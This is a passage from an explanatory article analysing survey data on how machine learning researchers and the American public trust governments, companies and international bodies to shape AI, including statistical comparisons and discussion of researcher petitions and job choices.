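| Apple | 1.18 (82) | 0.87 (38) | 0.31 | 0.01 to 0.61 |
| Amazon | 0.92 (81) | 0.63 (27) | 0.29 | 0.07 to 0.51 |
| Google | 1.40 (97) | 1.25 (37) | 0.15 | −0.15 to 0.45 |
| Microsoft | 1.41 (89) | 1.54 (32) | −0.13 | −0.42 to 0.16 |
| Facebook | 0.56 (80) | 0.74 (29) | −0.18 | −0.44 to 0.08 |
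| US military | 0.54 (39) | 1.00 (19) | −0.46 | −0.88 to −0.04 |

Academics rated scientific organisations higher than industry researchers did, perhaps because professional bodies such as AAAI play a larger part in academic life. Industry researchers rated the US military nearly twice as high as academics did, but only 19 of them rated it. The same number rated OpenAI, and chance could explain that gap.

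The regression found no overall difference by workplace. Compared with people in other kinds of workplace, academics gave ratings 0.02 higher and industry researchers 0.05 lower, with standard errors of about 0.08. Because the regression averaged trust over all actors, it would miss differences that cancel out, such as higher trust in scientific organisations and lower trust in the military. People with posts in both academia and industry count in both groups, which makes the groups look more alike.

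### Small groups and many comparisons

There are five comparisons for each of the 21 actors: China with the United States, each pair of the three regions, and academia with industry. If there were no real differences, about five of the 105 comparisons would still have p-values below 0.05 by chance.

None of the 21 differences between academia and industry remains significant after the Holm correction. The smallest p-value, for trust in scientific organisations, rises from about 0.004 to 0.08. The p-value for the difference between Europe and North America in researchers' trust in their own governments rises from 0.027 to 0.57. Either difference could be real, but the survey is weak evidence for both.

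The evidence for the main differences between China-educated and US-educated researchers is much stronger. The differences for the Chinese government, Tencent and Alibaba remain clearly significant after the same correction, while Apple's is borderline. Those for Baidu and the Chinese military fit the pattern but are not individually significant after correction. Zhang and colleagues applied the correction to their own regressions, where the effect of studying in China and the interaction term both remained significant.

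A non-significant result in a small group is not evidence of agreement. Many of the differences between China-educated and US-educated researchers have a standard error of about 0.2, so a true gap would need to be about 0.56, or more than half a step on the scale, to have an 80% chance of being detected.

Country of first degree is also an imperfect measure of origin. Carnegie Endowment (2025) used it to trace the careers of 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019, but called it a "rough proxy". Zwetsloot and colleagues noted that it could misclassify the citizenship of up to 20% of people in an earlier sample of AI specialists.

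The country where researchers earned their degrees is an even poorer guide to where they live. MacroPolo (2020), a think tank that tracks AI talent, found that China produced more top-tier researchers than any other country but that most of them left for the United States. The GovAI respondents fit this pattern, since about 65 raters had Chinese degrees but only 21 people in the whole survey lived in China. People who emigrate may trust their home country's institutions less than those who stay. But Zwetsloot and colleagues found that 53% of respondents with Chinese degrees put their chance of moving to China within three years above one in four, which might have made some of them careful about criticising its government.

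According to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, nearly 70% of researchers with first degrees from China were still there in 2025, more than double the 2019 share. A survey with the same design would now reach many more researchers who stayed in China, whose opinions the 2019 survey barely recorded.

### The order within each group

Despite these differences, every group with published results rated all the scientific and international bodies above all the governments and militaries. The table compares the lowest-rated of the five scientific and international bodies (counting the Partnership on AI) with the highest-rated government or military and the highest-rated company.

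| Group | Lowest scientific or international body | Highest government or military | Highest company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studied in the US | EU, 1.64 (25) | Own government, 1.14 (21) | OpenAI, 1.44 (24) |
| Studied in China | Partnership on AI, 1.80 (22) | Own government, 1.36 (15) | Microsoft, 1.90 (16) |
| Studied in Europe | Partnership on AI, 1.80 (16) | Own government, 1.64 (22) | DeepMind, 1.47 (25) |
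| Studied in North America | UN, 1.68 (25) | Own government, 1.17 (24) | OpenAI, 1.44 (25) |
| Studied in Asia | UN, 1.58 (42) | Own government, 1.30 (39) | OpenAI, 1.76 (39) |
| Work in academia | UN, 1.77 (92) | Own government, 1.30 (72) | OpenAI, 1.55 (92) |
| Work in industry | UN, 1.66 (37) | Own government, 1.12 (28) | Microsoft, 1.54 (32) |
| Work in the US | UN, 1.77 (52) | US government, 1.11 (55) | OpenAI, 1.59 (54) |

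The lead over companies was less consistent. China-educated researchers rated Microsoft above the UN and the Partnership on AI, and the wider Asian group rated OpenAI, Microsoft and Google above the UN. All eight groups rated scientific organisations, the EU and the intergovernmental research organisation above every company.

The eight groups overlap, so their results are not independent confirmations. The margin is also small in some groups. Among researchers who had studied in Europe, trust in the Partnership on AI was only 0.16 higher than trust in their own governments, a difference smaller than its standard error of 0.21.

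## How did researchers' trust compare with the American public's?

Machine learning researchers and American adults ranked the US military and the United Nations very differently. Researchers working in the United States gave the US military a mean rating of 0.73 on the scale from 0 to 3. The public gave it 1.56, tied for the highest rating the public gave any organisation. Researchers gave the UN a mean of 1.74, and the public gave it 1.06. The two groups put most other organisations in a similar order, but researchers' ratings differed much more from one organisation to another.

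The public's ratings come from a survey that Zhang and Dafoe (2020) reported in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Both later worked on the GovAI survey of researchers.

### The 2018 public survey

The polling company YouGov interviewed 2,387 American adults online in June 2018. It selected 2,000 of them to match the adult population on gender, age, race and education, then weighted their answers to correct remaining imbalances, including in how they voted in the 2016 presidential election.

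Zhang and Dafoe asked people how much confidence they had in various organisations "to develop AI in the best interests of the public", and how much they had in organisations to "manage the development and use of AI" in the public's best interests. For each question, respondents rated five organisations chosen at random, from a list of 15 for developing AI and 13 for managing it. The US military and university researchers were only on the first list, and the UN, scientific organisations and the Partnership on AI were only on the second. Answers ranged from "no confidence" (0) to "a great deal of confidence" (3), the same four-point scale that machine learning researchers later used to rate their trust.

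Americans had low to moderate confidence in every organisation. The table shows the weighted percentage of respondents who chose each answer for seven of the organisations in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*.

| Organisation | Question | A great deal | A fair amount | Not too much | None | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University researchers | Develop | 14 | 36 | 22 | 13 | 15 |
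| US military | Develop | 17 | 32 | 24 | 14 | 12 |
| Technology companies | Manage | 8 | 34 | 25 | 20 | 13 |
| Scientific organisations | Manage | 8 | 30 | 25 | 15 | 21 |
| United Nations | Manage | 6 | 22 | 26 | 32 | 13 |
| US federal government | Manage | 7 | 20 | 28 | 32 | 13 |
| Facebook | Develop | 4 | 14 | 26 | 41 | 13 |

Half of the respondents had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers, and 49% had at least that much in the US military. No other organisation reached 45%. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Baobao Zhang said that university researchers and the military also rank highest when pollsters ask Americans about trust in general. She described 50% as "not super high" and a bit concerning.

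The public's opinion of the military on AI may therefore reflect its general reputation more than anything people knew about its use of AI. Zhang and colleagues cite a poll in which 83% of American adults had at least a fair amount of confidence in the military to act in the public's interest. The AI survey's figure of 49% is much lower, and undecided respondents explain only part of the difference.

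Facebook came last. The survey took place about two months after Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to Congress about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, but the scandal cannot be the only reason for the public's distrust. Zhang and Dafoe had already found unusually low confidence in Facebook in a pilot survey in July 2017, before the scandal became prominent. Researchers may also have had older doubts about the company.

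### The ratings side by side

Eleven organisations appeared in both surveys. Where the public rated an organisation on both questions, the combined figure is the average of all the answers. The 95% intervals are approximate.

| Actor | Researchers | Public: develop | Public: manage | Public: combined | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific organisations | 2.12 | – | 1.35 | 1.35 | 0.77 | 0.64 to 0.90 |
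| Intergovernmental research organisation | 2.08 | 1.42 | 1.27 | 1.34 | 0.74 | 0.61 to 0.87 |
| United Nations | 1.74 | – | 1.06 | 1.06 | 0.68 | 0.51 to 0.85 |
| Partnership on AI | 1.89 | – | 1.35 | 1.35 | 0.54 | 0.41 to 0.67 |
| Microsoft | 1.43 | 1.40 | 1.24 | 1.31 | 0.12 | −0.03 to 0.27 |
| Google | 1.35 | 1.34 | 1.20 | 1.26 | 0.09 | −0.06 to 0.24 |
| US government | 0.94 | – | 1.05 | 1.05 | −0.11 | −0.27 to 0.05 |
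| Apple | 1.05 | 1.29 | 1.20 | 1.24 | −0.19 | −0.34 to −0.04 |
| Facebook | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.88 | −0.30 | −0.43 to −0.17 |
| Amazon | 0.88 | 1.33 | 1.24 | 1.28 | −0.40 | −0.53 to −0.27 |
| US military (researchers in the US) | 0.73 | 1.56 | – | 1.56 | −0.83 | −1.04 to −0.62 |

Zhang and colleagues published the public's ratings in two supplementary tables that do not quite agree. One gives separate means for developing and managing AI. The other combines the two questions and supplies the figures for their main chart. They describe the combined figures as averages, but Facebook's is 0.78, which is lower than both of its separate means. The combined figures for the other four companies and the intergovernmental research organisation are also lower, by about 0.04 to 0.06. This comparison uses the separate means because the percentages in *Appendix B* reproduce them to within about 0.01.

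The two groups differed most on the US military. American adults rated it half a point above the UN, while researchers rated it a full point below. Both gaps are far too large to be due to chance.

Researchers also rated scientific organisations and the intergovernmental research organisation about three-quarters of a point higher than the public did, a slightly larger gap than for the UN. But these bodies were also near the top of the public's list, so the two groups disagreed more about how much to trust them than about where they ranked. The public rated university researchers equally highly, which suggests that its moderate rating of AAAI-style organisations did not come from a particular distrust of scientists. The researchers' list did not include universities.

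The US government is one of the few organisations that researchers and the public trusted about equally, with both giving it a mean rating close to "not too much". The public's rating is for trust in the "federal government" to manage AI. The public gave the "civilian government" a slightly higher mean, 1.16, when asked about developing AI.

### How similar were the two rankings?

A rank correlation compares how two groups order the same items and ignores the size of the gaps between items. Spearman's version runs from 1, when the orders are identical, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other. A value of 0 means the orders are unrelated.

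The calculation ranks the organisations separately for each group, then squares the difference between each organisation's two ranks. Organisations with equal ratings get the average of the ranks they would occupy, so the two that tied for second and third among the public are both ranked 2.5.

| Actor | Researchers' rank | Public's rank | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific organisations | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
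| Intergovernmental research organisation | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Partnership on AI | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| United Nations | 4 | 9 | 5 | 25 |
| Microsoft | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Google | 6 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Apple | 7 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| US government | 8 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Amazon | 9 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| US military | 10 | 1 | 9 | 81 |
| Facebook | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 127.5. With *n* organisations, the correlation is

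1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 127.5 / (11 × 120) = 0.42.

This is a moderate correlation, and the military and the UN account for 106 of the 127.5. Leaving out both and ranking the other nine organisations again raises the correlation to 0.87. The military has a much larger effect than the UN, since leaving out only the military gives a correlation of 0.77 and leaving out only the UN gives 0.47.

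Removing the two largest differences in rank is bound to make the rankings look more alike, so 0.87 overstates how far the groups agreed overall. But it shows that their disagreement about order was concentrated in two organisations. The result is the same with either of the two published sets of public ratings, because both put the eleven organisations in the same order.

The middle of the public's ranking is also uncertain. Amazon is two places above Apple, but their ratings differ by only 0.04, so another sample of 2,000 people could easily have reversed some of these positions.

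### Why the public's ratings were closer together

Researchers' ratings of all 21 actors ranged from 0.30 to 2.12. The public's ratings varied much less, from 0.88 for Facebook to 1.56 for university researchers and the military. This is partly because Zhang and Dafoe did not ask Americans about the Chinese government, military or companies. But on the eleven organisations that both groups rated, researchers' ratings still ranged from 0.58 to 2.12, a span more than twice as wide as the public's.

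On average, researchers trusted the eleven organisations about as much as the public did, with mean ratings of 1.34 and 1.24 respectively. Researchers had more trust in scientific and international bodies and less in the military and some companies, and these differences mostly cancelled out.

"Don't know" answers explain a little of the public's narrow range. Between 11% and 23% of respondents chose this answer, depending on the organisation, with the highest rate for the item that gave OpenAI as an example. As in the later survey of researchers, the team replaced these answers with an overall mean. The percentages in *Appendix B* make it possible to see the effect:

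- **University researchers:** the people who gave an opinion averaged 1.60, and the published mean is 1.56.
- **NATO:** the average was 1.14, and the published mean is 1.17.
- **Facebook (developing AI):** the average was 0.79, and the published mean is 0.85.

All three means moved towards about 1.3, the average for all 15 organisations on that question. Without the substitution, the public's ratings would be slightly further apart, but their range would still be only about half as wide as the researchers'.

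Zhang and colleagues describe their treatment of missing answers in almost the same words as Zhang and Dafoe's team, so they probably also replaced researchers' "I don't know" answers with one mean across all actors rather than a separate mean for each. If so, researchers' true ratings of the actors were also slightly further apart than the published ones.

When the mean rating was near the middle of the scale, opinions were usually divided. For example, about 17% of Americans had a great deal of confidence in the military to develop AI, and 14% had none. Researchers agreed with one another more than the public did about some of the organisations they trusted. The standard deviation of their ratings of scientific organisations was about 0.6, compared with about 0.9 among members of the public who gave an opinion.

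The public also made fewer distinctions than researchers when both surveys asked respondents to rate, again from 0 to 3, how important it is for technology companies and governments to manage 13 problems with AI over the next ten years. The public's mean ratings ranged from 2.47 to 2.62, while researchers' ranged from 1.77 to 2.59. The public's means had less room to vary because they were close to the top of the scale, but the pattern is consistent with people having only a general impression of a subject that researchers knew in detail.

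The two groups gave most of these problems similar ratings. Data privacy, surveillance and the safety of self-driving vehicles were among the top five for both. The exception was competition between the United States and China over AI, which the public rated 2.52 and researchers 1.77. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some researchers thought the competition was dangerous but doubted that companies and governments could reduce the danger by managing it carefully.

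### Did researchers trust technology companies less?

In the published comparison, researchers rated their trust in technology companies at 0.98 on average, and the public rated theirs at 1.33. These figures measure different things, so the sizeable gap between them may be misleading. The researchers' figure is an average over named companies, including three Chinese ones that the public never rated, while the public's figure comes from a single item labelled "tech companies".

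Americans rated "tech companies" in general higher than any individual company. For managing AI, "tech companies" scored 1.33, while Microsoft and Amazon, the best-rated companies, scored 1.24. The pattern was the same for developing AI, where "tech companies" scored 1.44 and Microsoft 1.40. Respondents may have thought favourably of the industry as a whole without having Facebook in mind.

Both surveys included Google, Facebook, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon by name. Giving each company equal weight, the researchers' average is

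(1.35 + 0.58 + 1.05 + 1.43 + 0.88) / 5 = 1.06.

The public's average for the same five is 1.13 using the published combined figures, or 1.19 using the separate means for the two questions. The gap between the groups is about 0.07 or 0.13, compared with 0.35 in the published comparison. The standard error of the difference would be about 0.03 if all the ratings were independent, but it is larger because people who trust one technology company tend to trust others. The smaller gap could therefore be due to chance, and the larger is only about an eighth of a step on the scale.

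The average also hides differences between companies. Researchers rated Google and Microsoft about as highly as the public did, or slightly higher. They rated Apple, Facebook and Amazon lower, with the widest gap for Amazon. The public gave the four companies other than Facebook similar ratings, between 1.24 and 1.31, while researchers' ratings of the same four ranged from 0.88 to 1.43.

The two groups' ratings of OpenAI can't be compared fairly, although they are close, at 1.44 from the public and 1.50 from researchers. The public rated the category "a non-profit AI research organization (e.g., OpenAI)" before OpenAI changed its legal form. Researchers rated OpenAI by name afterwards, when it was no longer purely a non-profit.

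### How comparable are the surveys?

The wording of the questions may explain part of the disagreement about the military and the UN. Researchers had to assume that every organisation had the power to shape AI, but the public did not. An American who considered the military competent and the UN ineffective could therefore have rated the military higher, even without thinking its intentions were better.

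Zhang and Dafoe say their questions focused on whether organisations would serve the public interest, and leave competence to future research. But "confidence" to develop or manage AI can easily include a judgement of ability. Neither survey tried both wordings on the same group, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap came from the wording. The public also rated the military only on developing AI and the UN only on managing it. Most organisations on both lists scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher for developing AI than for managing it. If the same applied to the military, its rating for managing AI would have been about 1.4, still nearly twice the researchers' rating.

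The public survey also included short descriptions of unfamiliar organisations, which respondents could read by moving the cursor over the name. These described AAAI as promoting "research in, and responsible use of AI" and OpenAI as an organisation that "seeks to develop safe AI". The descriptions could have made people more favourable to these organisations, in which case the gap between researchers' and the public's trust in scientific organisations would be even wider without them.

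The surveys were fifteen months apart, and opinions of some organisations may have changed between them. The researchers were also an international group, while the public sample was entirely American, but location does not explain the main differences. The figure of 0.73 for the US military comes only from researchers working in the United States. Those researchers rated the UN 1.77, almost the same as the whole sample's 1.74, and the US government 1.11, close to the public's 1.05. They trusted all the other scientific and international bodies at least as much as the UN.

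Many researchers working in the United States had grown up elsewhere, so those with American first degrees provide another check. Only 22 of them rated the UN, giving it an average of 1.73, and only 17 rated the US military, giving it 0.92. The approximate 95% interval for the gap between their rating of the military and the public's is 0.24 to 1.04. Their average for the five American companies was 1.05. If their ratings are used instead of the full sample's, the rank correlation with the public's ratings is still 0.42, and it rises to 0.81 without the military and the UN.

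Differences in gender and education could matter more than differences in nationality. About nine in ten of the researchers were men, compared with just under half of the public sample. Only 31% of the public sample had graduated from a four-year college. Some of the gap in trust may therefore be due to the researchers' gender or education rather than their knowledge of AI.

Data from the survey of the American public would allow a partial test of this explanation. Unlike the researchers' individual answers, these data are openly available, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix A*. The sample includes 195 people with degrees in computer science or engineering, about 65 of whom would have rated each organisation on developing AI. If these graduates trusted the military as much as other Americans did, a technical education alone would be a poor explanation for researchers'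 distrust.

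## What do the ratings measure, and do researchers act on them?

The trust ratings mostly measure whether researchers thought an organisation would have good intentions if it had great influence over AI. They are a worse measure of whether researchers considered the organisation competent or entitled to that influence. Researchers' public protests are partly consistent with the ratings, and their choices of employer seem inconsistent with them, but both are weak evidence of trust.

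### Motives, ability and integrity

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), a standard account of why people trust, distinguishes the trusted party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular field. Benevolence is a wish to do good to the person placing the trust, apart from any profit motive. Integrity means keeping to principles that person finds acceptable. The three can vary independently, and a lack of any one can undermine trust.

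A researcher might consider a leading AI company extremely able because it builds the best systems, but doubt that it would put the public ahead of its shareholders. The same researcher might believe that UN officials mean well but lack the expertise to oversee such systems. Someone who rejects the purpose of an army's rules may think the army lacks integrity in this sense, even if it follows those rules faithfully.

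GovAI asked respondents to assume that each organisation already had great influence, so they could ignore whether the UN, for example, would ever get the money or authority to govern AI. But GovAI did not ask them to assume that an organisation would use its power wisely. A well-meaning organisation with poor judgement could still harm the public, so some low ratings may reflect doubts about competence.

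The answers also do not distinguish between confidence in an institution's benevolence, in its integrity, and in outside control over it. Someone might expect the EU to serve the public because its officials care, because they respect its treaties, or because courts would stop them from doing otherwise. Mayer and colleagues would not count reliance on the courts as trust, which they define as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party whether or not one can monitor or control it. The distinction matters because courts might struggle to restrain an organisation with great power over AI.

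Respondents also had to decide for themselves who "the public" was. A researcher who believed that the US military would protect Americans but endanger people elsewhere could defend either a high or a low rating.

Trust is also different from legitimacy. Someone could trust OpenAI's intentions and still think that no private company should decide how the world uses AI. They could also dislike their own government's plans but accept its right to make them, because voters can remove it. The question presupposed that each organisation had influence, so respondents could not object to how it had gained that influence.

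The order of the questions may also have affected the ratings. Immediately before the trust question, Zhang and colleagues asked each respondent how important it was to manage five problems with AI, chosen at random from a list of 13. The list included surveillance, competition between the United States and China, and treaties on autonomous weapons. About 38% of respondents would therefore have read the item on weapons shortly before rating a military or a government. Because the selection was random, the team could check whether those people gave militaries lower ratings than others did, but they have not published such a comparison.

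### The organisation that did not exist

The intergovernmental AI research organisation had no track record, so respondents were rating an idea when they gave it 2.08. In Mayer and colleagues' model, people who know nothing about another party rely on their general propensity to trust. That propensity cannot fully explain this rating, since respondents gave the organisation almost a full point more than the average actor. They probably drew on what they knew of CERN.

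People educated in Europe, where CERN is based, gave the hypothetical body an average rating of 2.22 (30 ratings), compared with 2.14 from those educated in North America (30) and 1.89 from those educated in Asia (33). People educated in Europe may have rated it higher because they think well of the real CERN. But the gap between Europe and Asia is barely statistically significant, and it is one of many comparisons that the published breakdowns allow, so it may be due to chance.

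The 2018 survey of the American public gives a rough idea of how much an organisation gains from being unnamed. Americans rated "tech companies" in general 0.20 higher than the average of the five named companies for developing AI, and 0.17 higher for managing it. Leaving out Facebook removes about half of the first gap and a third of the second. If researchers had favoured an unnamed research body by 0.20, its adjusted rating would be 1.88, still well above OpenAI's 1.50. Having no record could explain why this body scored higher than the UN or the EU more easily than why it scored higher than every company.

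### Why did scientific and international bodies come top?

Zhang and colleagues gave respondents a text box to explain their views on Project Maven, but didn't ask them to explain their trust ratings. Readers can therefore only infer the reasons for the ranking, and several explanations could be true at once.

Researchers may have favoured their own institutions. Many belong to scientific associations, review papers for them or attend their conferences. Academics rated these associations higher than industry researchers did, which fits this explanation, but the difference is not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Among industry researchers, the associations came only fourth, at 1.77, behind the CERN-like body (2.03), the Partnership on AI (1.93) and the EU (1.88).

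Loyalty to one's own group explains other ratings less well. Industry researchers did not trust companies more than academics did. Researchers educated in Europe rated the EU no higher (1.96) than those educated in Asia did (2.15). A better test of loyalty would ask researchers which associations they belong to and compare members' ratings with non-members'.

Researchers may also have trusted international bodies because these had little power over AI and so few chances to misuse it. The ratings of governments fit this explanation. Researchers trusted the US and Chinese governments, which had the most influence over AI, less than researchers outside the United States trusted their own governments. But researchers trusted the EU more than the UN, even though the EU was more powerful. By 2019 it had introduced a strict data protection law and fined Google billions of euros. An experiment could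 test the explanation by describing the same body to one random group as an adviser and to another as a regulator with the power to shut down AI projects.

Researchers who read a company's papers and know its staff may trust it more because they come to respect it, or less because they learn how commercial pressure affects its decisions. Industry researchers presumably know most about how companies work, so their ratings suggest that closer knowledge did not raise their opinion of companies in general, although it may have raised their opinion of particular ones. Asking respondents whether they had worked or collaborated with each organisation would help distinguish these effects.

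Political outlook may also affect the ratings. In the United States, Democrats have long viewed the UN more favourably than Republicans, and Republicans have had more confidence in the military. The researchers' ratings look like those of a left-leaning or internationalist group, but GovAI did not ask about their politics. American party loyalties could not fully explain the ratings, since researchers educated in Europe and Asia also rated the UN far above the military of the country where they worked.

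The open data from the 2018 public survey would allow a partial test of whether politics and education explain the gap between researchers and the public. If Democrats with university degrees rated the UN and the military about as the US-based researchers did, at roughly 1.8 and 0.7, those two factors would be enough to explain the gap. If those Democrats' ratings were closer to the public average, something about the researchers' field or experience would be a more likely cause.

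### Researchers as an epistemic community

Zhang and colleagues describe AI researchers as an emerging "epistemic community", a term that political scientists use for networks of experts who influence policy. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on the subject, lists four things that members of such a community share:

- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes the problems in their field
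- standards for judging whether a claim is true
- a common policy project, which they believe will improve human welfare

Haas argues that governments turn to such experts when a problem is technical and the consequences of acting are uncertain. The experts explain causes and effects, propose policies and help states identify their interests. Their influence lasts longer if they gain positions in national administrations and international secretariats. The case studies in the issue include nuclear arms control, whaling and the ozone layer.

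Machine learning researchers share standards of evidence, which they apply when they review one another's papers. Their trust ratings also suggest some common values, since every group with published results preferred scientific and international bodies to governments and militaries. The evidence that they shared a policy agenda in 2019 is weaker. Most respondents (59%) agreed that research institutions should seriously discuss the ethics of publishing potentially harmful work before doing so, but they disagreed about what to publish. While 84% thought researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22% said the same of trained models.

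If experts gain influence through scientific associations and international secretariats, researchers may trust these bodies because people like themselves would have a say in them, which could explain the ranking. Consistent with this, they rated the CERN-like organisation, which scientists would presumably help to run, 0.34 above the UN, where diplomats decide (95% interval 0.14 to 0.54). This is a version of the explanation that researchers favour their own institutions, and we cannot distinguish it from admiration for CERN using the survey.

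Even a united community may have little effect on policy. Haas draws on a study of post-war economic planning in which experts could agree only on matters removed from political conflict, and concludes that the distribution of power between states limits what experts can achieve. Past successes are also hard to generalise from because, as Cross (2013) observes in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, most later research looked narrowly at groups of scientists and at single cases.

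### Petitions and open letters

The 2018 petition against Google's work on Project Maven fits the low ratings that researchers gave militaries a year later. In GovAI's survey, 59% of respondents supported Google's decision not to renew the Maven contract and 9% opposed it. The question's wording may have encouraged support, because Zhang and colleagues mentioned employees' ethical concerns but no arguments for keeping the contract.

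An employee could have signed the letter against Project Maven while still having a fair amount of trust in the US military, either because they objected to working for it or because they worried about Google's reputation abroad. Resigning is stronger evidence of conviction because it means giving up a job, but few people did so. In the GovAI survey, 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation took up lethal autonomous weapons. Project Maven only analysed drone footage, so the small number of resignations over it does not show that the survey respondents were exaggerating.

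In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight. They asked the companies not to punish staff for criticising them over risks, and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. Of the three protests, this letter expresses distrust of AI companies most directly, because the signatories wanted outsiders to be able to check the companies' claims. But only thirteen people signed it, nearly all of them current or former OpenAI employees, and six did not give their names.

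A much larger group signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July petition to the US government. The signatories warned that automating AI research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" AI development. The petition does not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

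Like the 2019 respondents, the signatories favoured international action over leaving each company to decide for itself. But they addressed their request to the US government, which the 2019 respondents had rated 0.94. The signatories may have trusted it more than those respondents did, or they may have thought no international effort could succeed without it. One signatory, John Schulman of the company Thinking Machines, wrote that he would also like companies to start designing such mechanisms before the government gets involved.

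Many of the employees who signed the statement were endorsing a position that their employers had already taken. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In June, Pachocki and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had proposed an international organisation that could slow AI development if necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

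Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to a well-known problem in game theory. In this simple version, each number shows how good an outcome is for one company, with 4 the best:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3 | 1 |
| Company races | 4 | 2 |

Racing gives the company a better result whatever its rival does (4 instead of 3 if the rival slows down, 2 instead of 1 if it races). The rival faces the same choice, so both race and get 2. Both would get 3 if they slowed down together, but for that they need an agreement that someone can enforce.

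A more optimistic version swaps the 3 and the 4, so that each company would prefer to slow down if its rival did too. If *p* is the probability that the rival slows down, slowing down has an expected payoff of 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) and racing has an expected payoff of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so slowing down is better when *p* is above one half. Companies in this position need reliable information about each other more than they need enforcement.

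In both versions, a signatory could think highly of their own employer's motives and still expect it to race its competitors. So the statement is better evidence that signatories distrust competition than that they distrust particular companies. The 2019 ratings are ambiguous in the same way, because a respondent who gave Google a low score may have doubted its ability to act well under competitive pressure rather than its intentions.

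### Why signatures are hard to interpret

People with strong opinions are more likely to sign a petition. Google's parent company had about 85,000 employees in early 2018, and fewer than 4% of them signed the Maven petition. The others may have disagreed, agreed but feared the consequences, or never seen it, so the signatures give only a minimum for support among staff. Many people didn't answer the GovAI survey either, but its team chose whom to invite and could compare those who answered with everyone invited.

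The signatures on the 2026 statement were spread unevenly across companies. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the public list saved on the day of publication, the software developer akrolsmir (2026) counted 1,134 signatories. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Google is many times larger than Anthropic but had about a third as many signatories. This could reflect different opinions, but it could equally reflect who organised the statement, how word of it spread and what employees thought their managers would tolerate. Almost a quarter of the signatories, 267, withheld their names, which suggests that some saw a risk in signing even though senior executives had signed.

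The petition's signatories also differ from the GovAI survey's respondents. They are AI company staff, including recruiters, sales staff, a content producer and a labour economist as well as researchers. None are academics, who made up 80% of GovAI's respondents, so we cannot tell from the petition whether the researchers surveyed in 2019 acted on their ratings.

Some people do protest repeatedly. At least three names from the 2024 letter, Neel Nanda, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, reappear on akrolsmir's list. Saunders and Ziegler, who both used to work at OpenAI, had by then joined Anthropic despite their distrust of AI companies' incentives.

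### Job choices

Most new AI PhDs go to work for companies, even though GovAI's respondents had little trust in most of the companies they rated. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), gives figures from an annual survey of computing departments in the United States and Canada. The shares are percentages of the graduates who entered one of the three sectors.

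| Year | Industry | Academia | Government | Share in industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 49% |
| 2019 | 180 | 65 | 4 | 72% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 77% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 65% |

The share of graduates going into industry fell after 2022 because more stayed in academia, while the number joining companies hardly changed. (Stanford HAI's figures show that only the number was flat, although its summary describes the share that way.) Of the 2024 graduates, including those who were self-employed, unemployed or in other situations, 63% went into industry.

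These graduates may have joined companies for reasons other than trust. The institutions that researchers rated highest offered few alternatives, because scientific associations employ few researchers and the CERN-like organisation did not exist. Companies often pay far more than universities and have more computing power, and permanent academic posts are scarce. The rise in academic jobs after 2022 is also poor evidence of falling trust in companies, since it could reflect more university hiring or a tighter job market.

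Mayer and colleagues explain that people may cooperate without trust because they have no good alternative, expect outside controls to prevent bad behaviour, or have little at stake themselves. These reasons can all apply to taking a job. A contract and employment law protect a new employee's salary, and the employee can leave. The GovAI question asked about the public's interest in how a company uses advanced AI, and one person's decision to join hardly puts that interest at risk. Some people may even take a job because they distrust a company and hope to influence it from within.

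A company can also recruit well despite low average trust, because it needs to attract only some researchers. Google's mean of 1.35 and standard deviation of 0.8 would fit 5% of respondents having a great deal of trust in it, 40% a fair amount, 40% not too much and 15% none. If the real answers were similar, Google could have filled all its posts with people who trusted it and still had many left over. Facebook's mean of 0.58 and standard deviation of 0.6 would fit only about 6% having a fair amount of trust, 46% not too much and 48% none. Yet Facebook also ran one of the leading AI laboratories, so some of its researchers may have worked there without much trust in the company.

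People may also have trusted their own employer more than the averages show. For example, if a quarter of the industry researchers who rated Google worked there and gave it 2, the rest must have given it an average of 1.0 to produce the published average of 1.25.

Following the same people over time would give better evidence than comparing the survey with general employment figures. Zhang and colleagues have each respondent's ratings and looked up their workplaces in 2019, so they could check whether respondents who trusted OpenAI or Google were more likely to join that company later, and whether those who distrusted their employer were more likely to leave. Each company received only about 100 to 130 ratings, and few of the raters would have joined it, so this could detect only a strong link between trust and career choices.

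## Has researchers' trust changed since 2019?

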